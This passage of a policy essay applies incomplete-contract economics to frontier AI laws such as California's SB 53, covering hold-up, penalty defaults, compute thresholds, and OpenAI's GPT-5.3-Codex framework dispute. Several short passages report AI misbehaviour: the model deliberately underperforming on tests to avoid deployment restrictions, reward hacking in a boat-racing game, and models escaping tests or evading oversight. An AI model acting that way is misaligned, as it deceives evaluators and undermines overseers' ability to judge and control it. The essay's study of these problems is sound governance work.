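Each term measures how much a little more investment would add to the manager's benefit. To invest the best amount for the pair, each manager would give full weight to the outcome in which talks succeed. Instead, each invests as if the talks had an even chance of failing, although in the model they never fail.

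If the plant buys the mine, it can order the cleaner coal, and the boiler becomes worth building. But the mine's manager is now an employee, and her boss can demand a share of the gains from any improvement before he lets her make it. If an idea takes effort she values at 6 and yields 10, she too would get 5, so she has no reason to try. Control should therefore go to the party whose unverifiable investment suffers more without it, though some distortion usually remains whoever has control.

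In frontier AI, the developer has most of the residual control. It decides, for example, how long to test a model and whether its own staff may use it. Grossman and Hart's reasoning offers some support for this arrangement, because a model's safety depends heavily on work that the developer's staff do and no statute can specify. A regulator with an unlimited veto could demand one costly change after another once a company had paid to train a model, and a company that expected this might invest less in everything, including safety research. But the regulator's investment also matters, and an agency with no say over the questions the rules leave open has little reason to hire people who could answer them.

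The right to decide is also of little use without knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to make a choice, from real authority, the capacity to make it in practice. A regulator that can't interpret a developer's test results has only formal authority. In the model, an agent who expects a knowledgeable superior to overrule her also has less reason to gather information. A developer might likewise put less effort into looking for dangerous abilities if finding one would give the regulator grounds to stop a release.

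### Could a clever contract bring out the truth?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged the foundations of this theory by arguing that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to say how likely various gains and losses are. Existing models already assumed this ability, since without it nobody could decide how much to invest. Such parties can write their contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. To get each other to report those details honestly, they can agree in advance on a game with suitable penalties.

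Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through a game of this kind. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but no court can tell. They want the buyer to pay the true value, so their contract sets these steps:

- The buyer announces the value. If he says 14, he pays 14 and the game ends.
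- If he says 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge him.
- A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party, who then offers the fine as a reward for a correct challenge. The buyer can now have the good for 6.
- If he takes it, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 herself, and each of them has an even chance of getting the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer says it is worth 10. If the seller challenges him, he will take the offer, because 14 − 6 = 8 is better than an even chance of getting 14, which is worth 7. The seller then collects 6 + 9 = 15, more than the 10 she would get by not challenging, so she challenges. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 he would have had by telling the truth.

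Now suppose the good really is worth 10. A challenged buyer would refuse the offer, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than the 5 he expects from the draw. The seller would end up with 5 − 9 = −4, so she never challenges an honest buyer. Both parties do best by being honest, and the court never has to know what the good is worth.

Moore and Hart answered in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to make the theory rigorous. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains that their argument depends on the parties' freedom to renegotiate. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the challenged party would gain by making even a justified challenge fail. But just before paying the outsider, both parties would do better to drop the clause and split the money. Maskin's solution is a random fine, in which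 the failed challenger has an equal chance of paying the other party a large sum or receiving the same sum from it. The other party gains nothing on average, but the fine is a harsh punishment for a challenger who dislikes risk.

Small doubts about the facts weaken Maskin and Tirole's case more. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues changed the game so that each party has slightly imperfect evidence about the good, and the buyer's evidence is much more reliable. Suppose the buyer's evidence points to 14 but he says 10. The seller has probably seen the same evidence, but if she expects buyers to be honest, she concludes that his evidence pointed to 10 and hers misled her. She doesn't challenge him, so he gains by lying, and buyers can't be counted on to be honest. This happens however small the doubt is. The paper also shows that, for a wide class of goals, any game with several stages can fail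 in some situation with arbitrarily little doubt.

People don't reliably play such games as intended, even when they have perfect information about the good's value. Even then, in a laboratory experiment reported in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017), the games failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases. Maskin conceded that real people may not be able to forecast payoffs as well as his argument requires. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Aghion and Holden, 2011) suggests that limited foresight and reasoning may be the central issue in the field.

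Maskin and Tirole's result has limited application to AI regulation. It implies that difficulty in describing events need not matter, but difficulty in proving them still can, as Maskin says. Their proof also assumes that both parties learn the true state of the world afterwards. They suspected that difficulty in describing events would matter just as little without this assumption, but a regulator that knew less than the developer still wouldn't know when to challenge it. A fine for a mistaken challenge would also do little to deter a public agency, because taxpayers would pay it. An employee or a rival developer might know enough to challenge and would certainly feel the fine, but the fine could also deter honest people who had only part of the evidence.

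Lawmakers can still borrow an idea from Maskin and Tirole. If they can't describe how a future model might do damage, they can write rules about the size and kind of damage and leave someone to work out the physical details later.

### Keeping quiet on purpose

A party with more information may also want to leave a gap in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Kathryn Spier's *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* (1992) for the idea that someone may not ask for a clause because the request would reveal private information. If an athlete asks a club for generous injury insurance, the club may suspect a bad knee and lower its offer, so the athlete says nothing and the contract doesn't cover injuries.

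If a developer asked lawmakers to clarify its duties when an agent escapes from a test, they would wonder whether one had already escaped. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, but the July break-in was already public, so the request revealed little.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) proposed a way for the law to discourage this kind of silence. When a contract doesn't settle a point, a court applies a default term. The court can choose the term most parties would have wanted, which saves them from having to write it. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes use a penalty default instead, which is a term the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to speak up to avoid it.

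Suppose a courier that loses a parcel owes at most $100 unless the sender has declared a higher value. Someone sending a $5,000 watch knows its value, but the courier doesn't. The low limit gives the sender a reason to declare the value, and the courier can then charge more and take more care. If the courier automatically owed the full value of anything it lost, the sender would not declare the value and would pay the ordinary rate.

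Under a penalty default for AI, regulators would assume the worst about anything a developer did not disclose. The EU has a mild version of this, in which a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk and a provider that disagrees has to give its reasons.

A penalty default fails if disclosure leaves the informed party worse off than silence, which can happen when the other side can exploit what it learns. For example, a regulator may require a cheap and effective precaution the year after a developer reveals it. A penalty default also needs a way to deter exaggeration. A sender who exaggerates the value of a watch pays a higher rate to ship it, but a developer that exaggerates its precautions pays nothing extra unless somebody checks.

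### One safeguard in three situations

Suppose a developer can install a safeguard that costs $10 million. The safeguard lowers the chance that its model causes $200 million of harm from 20% to 5%, so the expected harm falls from $40 million (0.20 × 200) to $10 million (0.05 × 200). That saves $30 million, for a net gain of $20 million. But other people suffer the harm, so a developer that cares only about its own costs will skip the safeguard unless a rule gives it a reason to install it. How well a rule can do that depends on what the regulator can see and prove.

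| Situation | Rule | Developer's expected cost with safeguard | Expected cost without it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | None | 10 | 0 | Skip |
| Care is verifiable | Fine of 15 for lacking the safeguard | 10 | 15 | Install |
| Care is observable but not verifiable | The same fine | 10 | 0 | Skip |
| Only the harm is verifiable | Damages of 200 if harm occurs | 10 + 10 = 20 | 40 | Install |

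When care is verifiable, any fine above 10 works if the enforcer always checks, but the fine must be larger if checks are only occasional. The regulator also has to know about the safeguard in advance and judge correctly that it is worth its cost.

When care is observable but not verifiable, the developer ignores the fine because the regulator would lose in court. Suppose the regulator could instead hold back a release without having to prove why, and a delay would cost the developer 25. The regulator sees that the safeguard is missing and blocks the release, so the developer spends 10 on the safeguard to avoid losing 25. But the same power would let the regulator insist on a further safeguard that costs 12 and prevents only 4 of expected harm. This is hold-up again, with the regulator in the position of the mine's owner, because the developer would pay for that safeguard too, at a net loss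 to society of 8.

When only the harm is verifiable, full damages lead the developer to install the safeguard even though nobody else can see it. As when an owner sells the business to the manager, whoever bears all the consequences has reason to weigh them properly. Partial damages can also be enough. In this example, the safeguard costs 10 and lowers the chance of having to pay damages by 15 percentage points, so it is worth buying once damages exceed 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67. Damages of 50 would not be enough, nor would damages of 200 if the company had only 50 to pay with.

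The accident itself is weak evidence of carelessness, because four out of five developers without the safeguard would have no accident, and one in twenty developers with it would still have one. This doesn't matter if a court awards damages for any harm, whether or not the developer was careful. If only careless developers had to pay, someone would again have to prove what the developer did.

### From private contracts to AI and to statutes

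Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied incomplete-contract theory to the design of AI objectives, not of statutes. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the paper treats this formula as an incomplete contract. In one of its examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race, which the designers had not anticipated.

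Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is about how people fill gaps in contracts. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that if she breaks it she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. They conjecture that any robust solution to this problem will need systems that can consult the norms of the society around them, as the worker does.

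A company is more like the worker than the robot, since it knows what outsiders expect and has lawyers to predict how a court would fill a gap. But it also profits from reading some gaps narrowly, and courts are reluctant to add unwritten duties to a statute that carries penalties, because companies need to know what it requires.

The comparison between contracts and statutes holds for the basic problem. The developer knows more than the regulator, a penalty works only if someone can prove the violation, and somebody ends up deciding what the text leaves open, whether or not the drafters chose that person. (Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu have built a separate theory of "incomplete law" around that decision.)

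The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the plant and the mine in Hart's example can both see what their contract left out, while a regulator may be among the last to find out what its rules left out.

A law, unlike a contract, also doesn't need both parties' agreement. Two companies sign a contract only if each expects to gain, and one can pay the other to accept an unwelcome term. Grossman and Hart could therefore assume that the parties would give control to whoever should have it. A developer can't decline SB 53, so California can impose terms that no company would have agreed to, but nothing ensures that the legislature gives authority to whoever should have it.

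People outside the negotiations also bear much of the harm, so renegotiation can make a regulation worse even when both sides agree to it. In the coal example, nobody else is affected, so any deal that both sides like is an improvement. But if a developer persuades a friendly regulator to waive the safeguard in the worked example, the developer saves 10 and the regulator avoids a dispute, while the public's expected loss rises by 30.

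Finally, laws are slow to amend. Grossman and Hart's managers can renegotiate at no cost as soon as they see what the contract missed, but California had still not amended SB 53 more than four months after the July break-in. This makes the choice of who has residual authority more important for a law than for a contract, because a bad decision under a statute may stand until the legislature acts. In Grossman and Hart's model, the wrong choice distorts investment, but the parties still reach the best final decision by bargaining.

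### Four responses

Lawmakers can respond to these problems in four ways, and can combine them.

Regulators can make facts verifiable by requiring records, agreeing on a standard for tests or sending in inspectors. In the worked example, the safeguard creates a net gain of 20, so proof is worth paying for if it costs less than 20 per model. With that proof, a regulator can enforce a fine that developers would otherwise ignore.

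Lawmakers can make the informed party reveal what it knows, through a disclosure duty or a penalty default. Under a penalty default, for example, a law could charge every developer 15 unless it proved that it had installed the safeguard. This would help whenever the developer, which has the logs, can prove its care more easily than a regulator can prove carelessness. It wouldn't reveal anything that the developer doesn't know.

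Rules can attach consequences to outcomes, for example by making developers pay damages for harm. A court needs evidence of the harm and its cause, but not of how the developer tested its model. The prospect of damages changes what a developer does beforehand only if the developer expects victims to trace the harm to it and expects to be able to pay.

Or they can give a named person or body the authority to settle what the text leaves open. An official with this authority can act on a fact that she can see but couldn't prove in court. The authority is safest with someone who understands the models and has reason to care about the people the models might harm. Developers usually understand the models better, but public agencies usually have more reason to care about those people, so neither is an obvious choice.

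## What can a rule be written on when the behaviour cannot be specified?

When lawmakers can't describe or prove the behaviour they care about, they can write a rule about something easier to measure. Dangerous driving is hard to prove, so the police enforce a speed limit that a camera can check, even though some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. Economists call a measurable stand-in like this a proxy.

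Frontier AI laws combine several substitutes for specifying the behaviour. SB 53, for instance, requires companies above certain thresholds of training compute and revenue to write a safety framework and follow it.

| Basis of the rule | What it measures | Who can check it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations that went into training a model | The developer, or an outsider with its logs | Misses small but capable models, and covers more ordinary ones every year |
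| Company revenue or spending | The size of the company | Accountants and tax authorities | Misses dangerous work at small companies |
| Tested capabilities | What a model did in a particular test | Anyone with access to the model and the test | Gives companies a reason not to test |
| Required steps | Whether the company followed a procedure | Anyone with the records | Draws effort away from steps not on the list |
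| Broad principles | Whether the company took enough care | An expert regulator or court | Costs a lot to enforce and leaves companies unsure what to do |
| Self-written frameworks | Whether the company kept its own promises | Depends on how precisely it wrote them | Rewards vague promises |

### Training compute

No research shows that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, meant the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

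The proxy soon became less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models at coding, a skill that matters for hacking, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, and a count of training operations doesn't include that time.

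Even counting the computing power used to train a model involves legal choices. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and it is unclear whether the computing power behind that data should count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is also unclear whether the repeated work should count. If a model kept learning after its release, its total would never be final. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and a company near the threshold would favour whichever method put it just below.

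The threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be far behind the frontier, but a small regulator would still have to divide its attention among all of them.

Compute has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a compute-based rule can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better proxy among the properties of models, but they would rather base the rule on the company.

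### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can check that figure, and the list of companies above the threshold changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

AI developers can be compared with banks. Pharmaceutical law regulates individual drugs, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank makes a mistake, so the law regulates the whole bank. An AI developer can likewise cause harm through poor security or a disloyal employee, whatever the properties of its latest model.

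Regulating the company would also avoid the question of when a model is new or "substantially modified", which the three state laws leave largely open. A company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability it found in the models it was training, storing or running, however it divided them into versions.

The states have partly done this by adding a revenue threshold to the compute threshold. Revenue is probably a worse proxy than research spending. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would have no duty to write a framework, however powerful its models were.

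A company could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well below the threshold, but admit they have no very good answer for those companies.

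### Tested capabilities

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. This is closer to what lawmakers care about, but somebody has to decide whether a model has the ability.

OpenAI faced that decision with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports that it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its tests of hacking ability. It completed 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, against about 53% for its predecessor, but those networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for its "High" level of cyber capability. The model solved none of the scenarios in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside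 security firm.

OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model was High. If a statute had applied only to models that "have" the capability, a company with the same results could have argued that its model wasn't covered, and a regulator would have struggled to prove otherwise.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

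Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a law triggered by dangerous findings gives companies a reason not to look for them. The public relies on the same companies for most of what it knows about these risks. Companies do sometimes report findings that cost them money. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model met the "Critical" cyber threshold in its own policy and needed stronger safeguards. By then it had paused some training and research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But this came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI was under close scrutiny, so it doesn't show what a company would do with a finding that nobody else was looking for.

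### Required steps

A regulator can more easily prove that a company skipped a required step than that its model is dangerous. For example, a law might require 1,000 hours of attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and the regulator could check the timesheets.

A rule requiring a set number of testing hours wouldn't measure how good the attempts were. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to produce forbidden answers. They found six that worked on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about 10 hours, though the two exercises differed. OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. Under a rule about hours, a company could hire less skilled testers, spend less and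 report fewer jailbreaks.

A list of required steps can also draw effort away from work that isn't on the list. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) examines this problem for workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. If a school ties pay to test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

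Suppose a developer's safety team has 10 units of effort. Each unit prevents 1 unit of harm when used on a listed item, such as a standard test of weapons knowledge, and 3 when used on an unlisted one, such as searching for unfamiliar failures. Without regulation, the team splits its effort equally and prevents 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20 units of harm. If a regulator then rewards only the listed item and the team moves all its effort there, it prevents 10.

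The rule might also lead the company to hire more people. Suppose the company adds 4 units of effort to the listed item but also moves 3 units to it from the unlisted one. The team now prevents 12 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 18 units of harm, still less than before, although it is working harder and its compliance record looks excellent. Each unit of effort moved prevents 2 fewer units of harm and each unit added prevents 1 more, so the rule reduces harm only if it adds more than twice as much effort as it diverts.

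A list of required tasks diverts effort from unlisted work only if both need the same people and the company would have done some of the unlisted work anyway. Even a crude list is therefore an improvement for the most careless developers, who were doing none of that work, but it can displace more of what careful developers already do.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes reward the measurable task only weakly, or pay a fixed salary. They also suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A law could do this by requiring a separate team, with its own budget, to look for risks that aren't on any list. A regulator could verify that the team existed and had money, but not how hard it looked for risks.

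### When a weak minimum lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows with a mathematical model that a minimum standard can also backfire when two companies share responsibility for a product. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and invests in its performance and safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare, and can improve both further. The two companies share the revenue. Before either invests, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both.

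A simplified version with safety alone shows the mechanism. Suppose each company earns 10 for every point of safety in the final product, and adding x points costs a company x². Without regulation, each adds 5 points, because going further would add more to its costs than to its earnings. The product then has 10 points of safety, and each company makes 10 × 10 − 5² = 75.

Suppose the regulator forbids the specialist from selling any product with fewer than 9 points of safety. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 9. It still makes 90 − 9² = 9, so it stays in the market. The developer makes 90 instead of 75, and the product has 9 points of safety instead of 10.

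Laufer and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games with quadratic costs, including this example, some minimum standard backfires in this way if the market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance. This happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without regulation, and not when the standard applies to the developer alone.

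Stronger standards on both companies can do better than no regulation. If the developer had to supply 10 points and the specialist had to reach 20, each would add 10 and earn a profit of 200 − 100 = 100. Neither would have added 10 points on its own, because the other could have taken the extra revenue without adding its own 10.

The result depends on the demanding assumptions that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale and punishes any shortfall, and that customers pay more for a safer product. Frontier regulators are far from able to measure safety that way. The three state laws also bind the developer and not the businesses that adapt its models, so they don't create the conditions for this kind of backfiring. Lawmakers who would regulate the uses of AI but not its developers have more reason to worry about it.

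### Principles, and who fills them in

Lawmakers could also drop proxies and require developers to take adequate care, leaving a regulator or court to decide later what that meant. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats this as a choice about when to decide what the law requires. A rule such as "do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" sets the limit before anyone acts, while a standard such as "do not drive at an excessive speed" leaves a court to decide much of its meaning afterwards, when applying it to a particular driver.

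In Kaplow's analysis, rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so the choice depends heavily on how often the same question comes up. Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $5 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each case, while a general standard costs $500,000 to write and $1 million to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after five cases. Traffic courts hear more cases than that in a morning, but a regulator that supervises a handful of AI developers may not reach five before the testing method is out of date. Reporting deadlines recur in the same form, so they suit a rule.

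Kaplow also argued that a standard is harder than a rule to interpret in advance, and that people who guess wrong may take too little care or too much. Frontier developers can afford lawyers to predict how a regulator will decide, but the lawyers need earlier decisions to work from, and so far there are hardly any.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments start with high-level principles for most matters and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. A principle might be that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule might require a particular evaluation protocol. They recommend combining this approach with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise.

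Their advice rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. Some are easy to accept, such as that the risks are changing quickly and that developers' interests differ from the public's. The doubtful one is that regulators, despite limited expertise and information, are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This seems right for a regulator that can question engineers and compare several companies' tests. But if a regulator has too few experts to do that, setting a principle is close to having no requirement, and a crude rule that a clerk can check may do more good.

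The EU is closest to this approach. It imposes a broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its Code of Practice offers a more detailed way to comply. The American states left most of the detail to the developers, adopting neither a general duty of care nor a detailed rulebook.

### Frameworks that developers write

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework has to describe its approach to ten topics:

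- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
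- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its own staff follow the framework
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight

SB 53 requires the developer to address every topic but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The developer chooses its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model reaches one. New York's requirements closely follow California's. Illinois will require much the same content, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, and its ban on material misstatements about framework compliance takes effect a year before the frameworks are due.

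Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone's approval. They must review them at least once a year, and in California and Illinois they must publish any material change within 30 days. California also requires them to justify the change. A company could therefore loosen a commitment, release a model the next day and tell the public three weeks later. Having to explain the change may deter some companies, but customers would already be using the model by the time the explanation was published.

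California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to write a framework. Only the Attorney General can seek it. Whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates against them, but Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* confirms that private parties can't sue over SB 53's other provisions. An outsider who thinks a company has broken its framework can only complain publicly or to the state.

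### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment when a model reached the High level of cyber capability. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had just treated a model as High for the first time, and the Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

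OpenAI had answered this argument in advance, in the system card it published with the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any High model needed the safeguards for internal use. But it said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it concluded that the safeguards weren't required.

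Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

The two readings differ in what the state would have to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, the safeguards were due as soon as OpenAI treated the model as High, which anyone could verify because OpenAI did so in a public document. On OpenAI's reading, the Attorney General would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy. Hardly anyone could verify that, since OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its experts' judgement.

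OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with both, it would have installed the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had no evidence yet that the model was inclined to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its research, and that it was already monitoring how its staff used the model. But this monitoring took place after the model had acted, and by OpenAI's own account it would not have protected adequately against the risks of internal use.

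No penalty or ruling on the complaint had become public by early December 2026. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public cannot tell whether the state investigated and accepted OpenAI's explanation or never examined the complaint.

In May, however, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It has no clause linking a level of cyber capability to misalignment safeguards. It has three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls them "exploratory" except where they concern AI improving itself, and promises "appropriate" safeguards. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) says it includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

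If the same dispute arose today, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. The state could argue that it was, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. A false statement about following either could also violate SB 53. There is no evidence that OpenAI separated the documents because of the complaint, and the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires a framework, gave it another reason to write a new one. Even so, any developer can now see the advantage of keeping its most precise promises out of the document the state enforces.

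### Who should pay for an unclear promise?

Lawyers have two traditional ways to deal with unclear wording, and they lead to opposite results here. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, so they tend to read unclear insurance policies in the customer's favour. When a statute imposes a punishment, courts tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, because the state chose the words and people need fair warning of what is forbidden.

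A safety framework has features of both, because the state imposes the penalty but the developer wrote the promise. The argument from fair warning is much weaker than usual, since the developer knows what it meant and can easily rewrite an unclear sentence. The public and the Attorney General can do neither. This is a good reason to interpret ambiguous wording against the developer.

The sums involved make this more important. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the July break-in adds about 20% to the computing power used, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On a project that used $100 million of computing power, that would cost $20 million, or 20 times California's maximum fine for one violation. If doubts were always resolved in the company's favour, it could publish a strict-sounding promise, enjoy the good publicity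 and later save the $20 million by interpreting the promise more loosely.

But treating unclear promises harshly would encourage companies to promise less. A developer that writes "we apply appropriate safeguards" runs little legal risk, because the state would struggle to prove a breach. Naming a threshold and a safeguard makes a breach easier to prove. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". As long as companies can choose what to promise, strict enforcement will fall most heavily on those that promise the most.

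The two problems need to be solved together. The legislature could require each framework to name its thresholds, the test for each one and the safeguard that follows, so that a company couldn't protect itself by being vague. Courts could then apply the stricter reading of an unclear term unless the company had published a clarification before releasing the model. This would work like the penalty defaults that Ayres and Gertner proposed for contracts. A company could still have the looser reading if it said so early enough for others to object.

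Some companies would be found in violation because of an ambiguity they hadn't noticed, and OpenAI said it had only recently noticed this one. A court could reduce the fine for such a mistake, since SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. But a company's honest mistake about its own wording is still a poor reason to leave out the safeguard.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The best-developed defence of self-written frameworks comes from Ziosi and twelve co-authors in the Carnegie Endowment's November report. They call California's approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the developers' claims. The accumulated evidence should help lawmakers write better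 rules later.

This approach can adapt faster than the other substitutes. A developer can revise its framework in the week it discovers a new risk, while a legislature may need a year to change a threshold. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

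The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports part of this argument. Because OpenAI had published its framework and system card, a small outside group could compare them within days and find a possible breach. Before 2026, a breach would have carried no penalty under SB 53. But ten months later, the public still doesn't know whether any official has checked OpenAI's claim about long-range autonomy.

Ziosi and co-authors accept that the checking needs to improve. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how detailed frameworks should be as an open question, which the state has to settle early.

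California will have to find people who can do the checking, and the Carnegie report's list of contributors suggests there are few of them. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, now works at OpenAI.

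## Will disclosure duties bring out what the developer knows?

State officials and outside groups that check a developer's promises need to know what the company found when it tested its models. All four frontier laws require developers to disclose some of this information. A well-known argument in economics, that companies would reveal it anyway, fails for reasons that help explain what a disclosure duty has to do.

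### Why silence should be bad news

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, show how buyers can get the truth out of a seller just by being suspicious. Their argument assumes that the seller knows how good its product is and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers know this.

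Suppose every developer has measured the risk of its newest model on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, and each level is equally likely. A developer can publish its result or keep quiet, but can't falsify it. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, which is 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 then look more dangerous than they are, so they publish. Customers can now work out that the silent developers are at 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a developer at level 3 gains by publishing too. The remaining levels, 4 and 5, average 4.5, so developers at level 4 also publish. Only developers at level 5 stay silent, and everyone can tell that they are at level 5.

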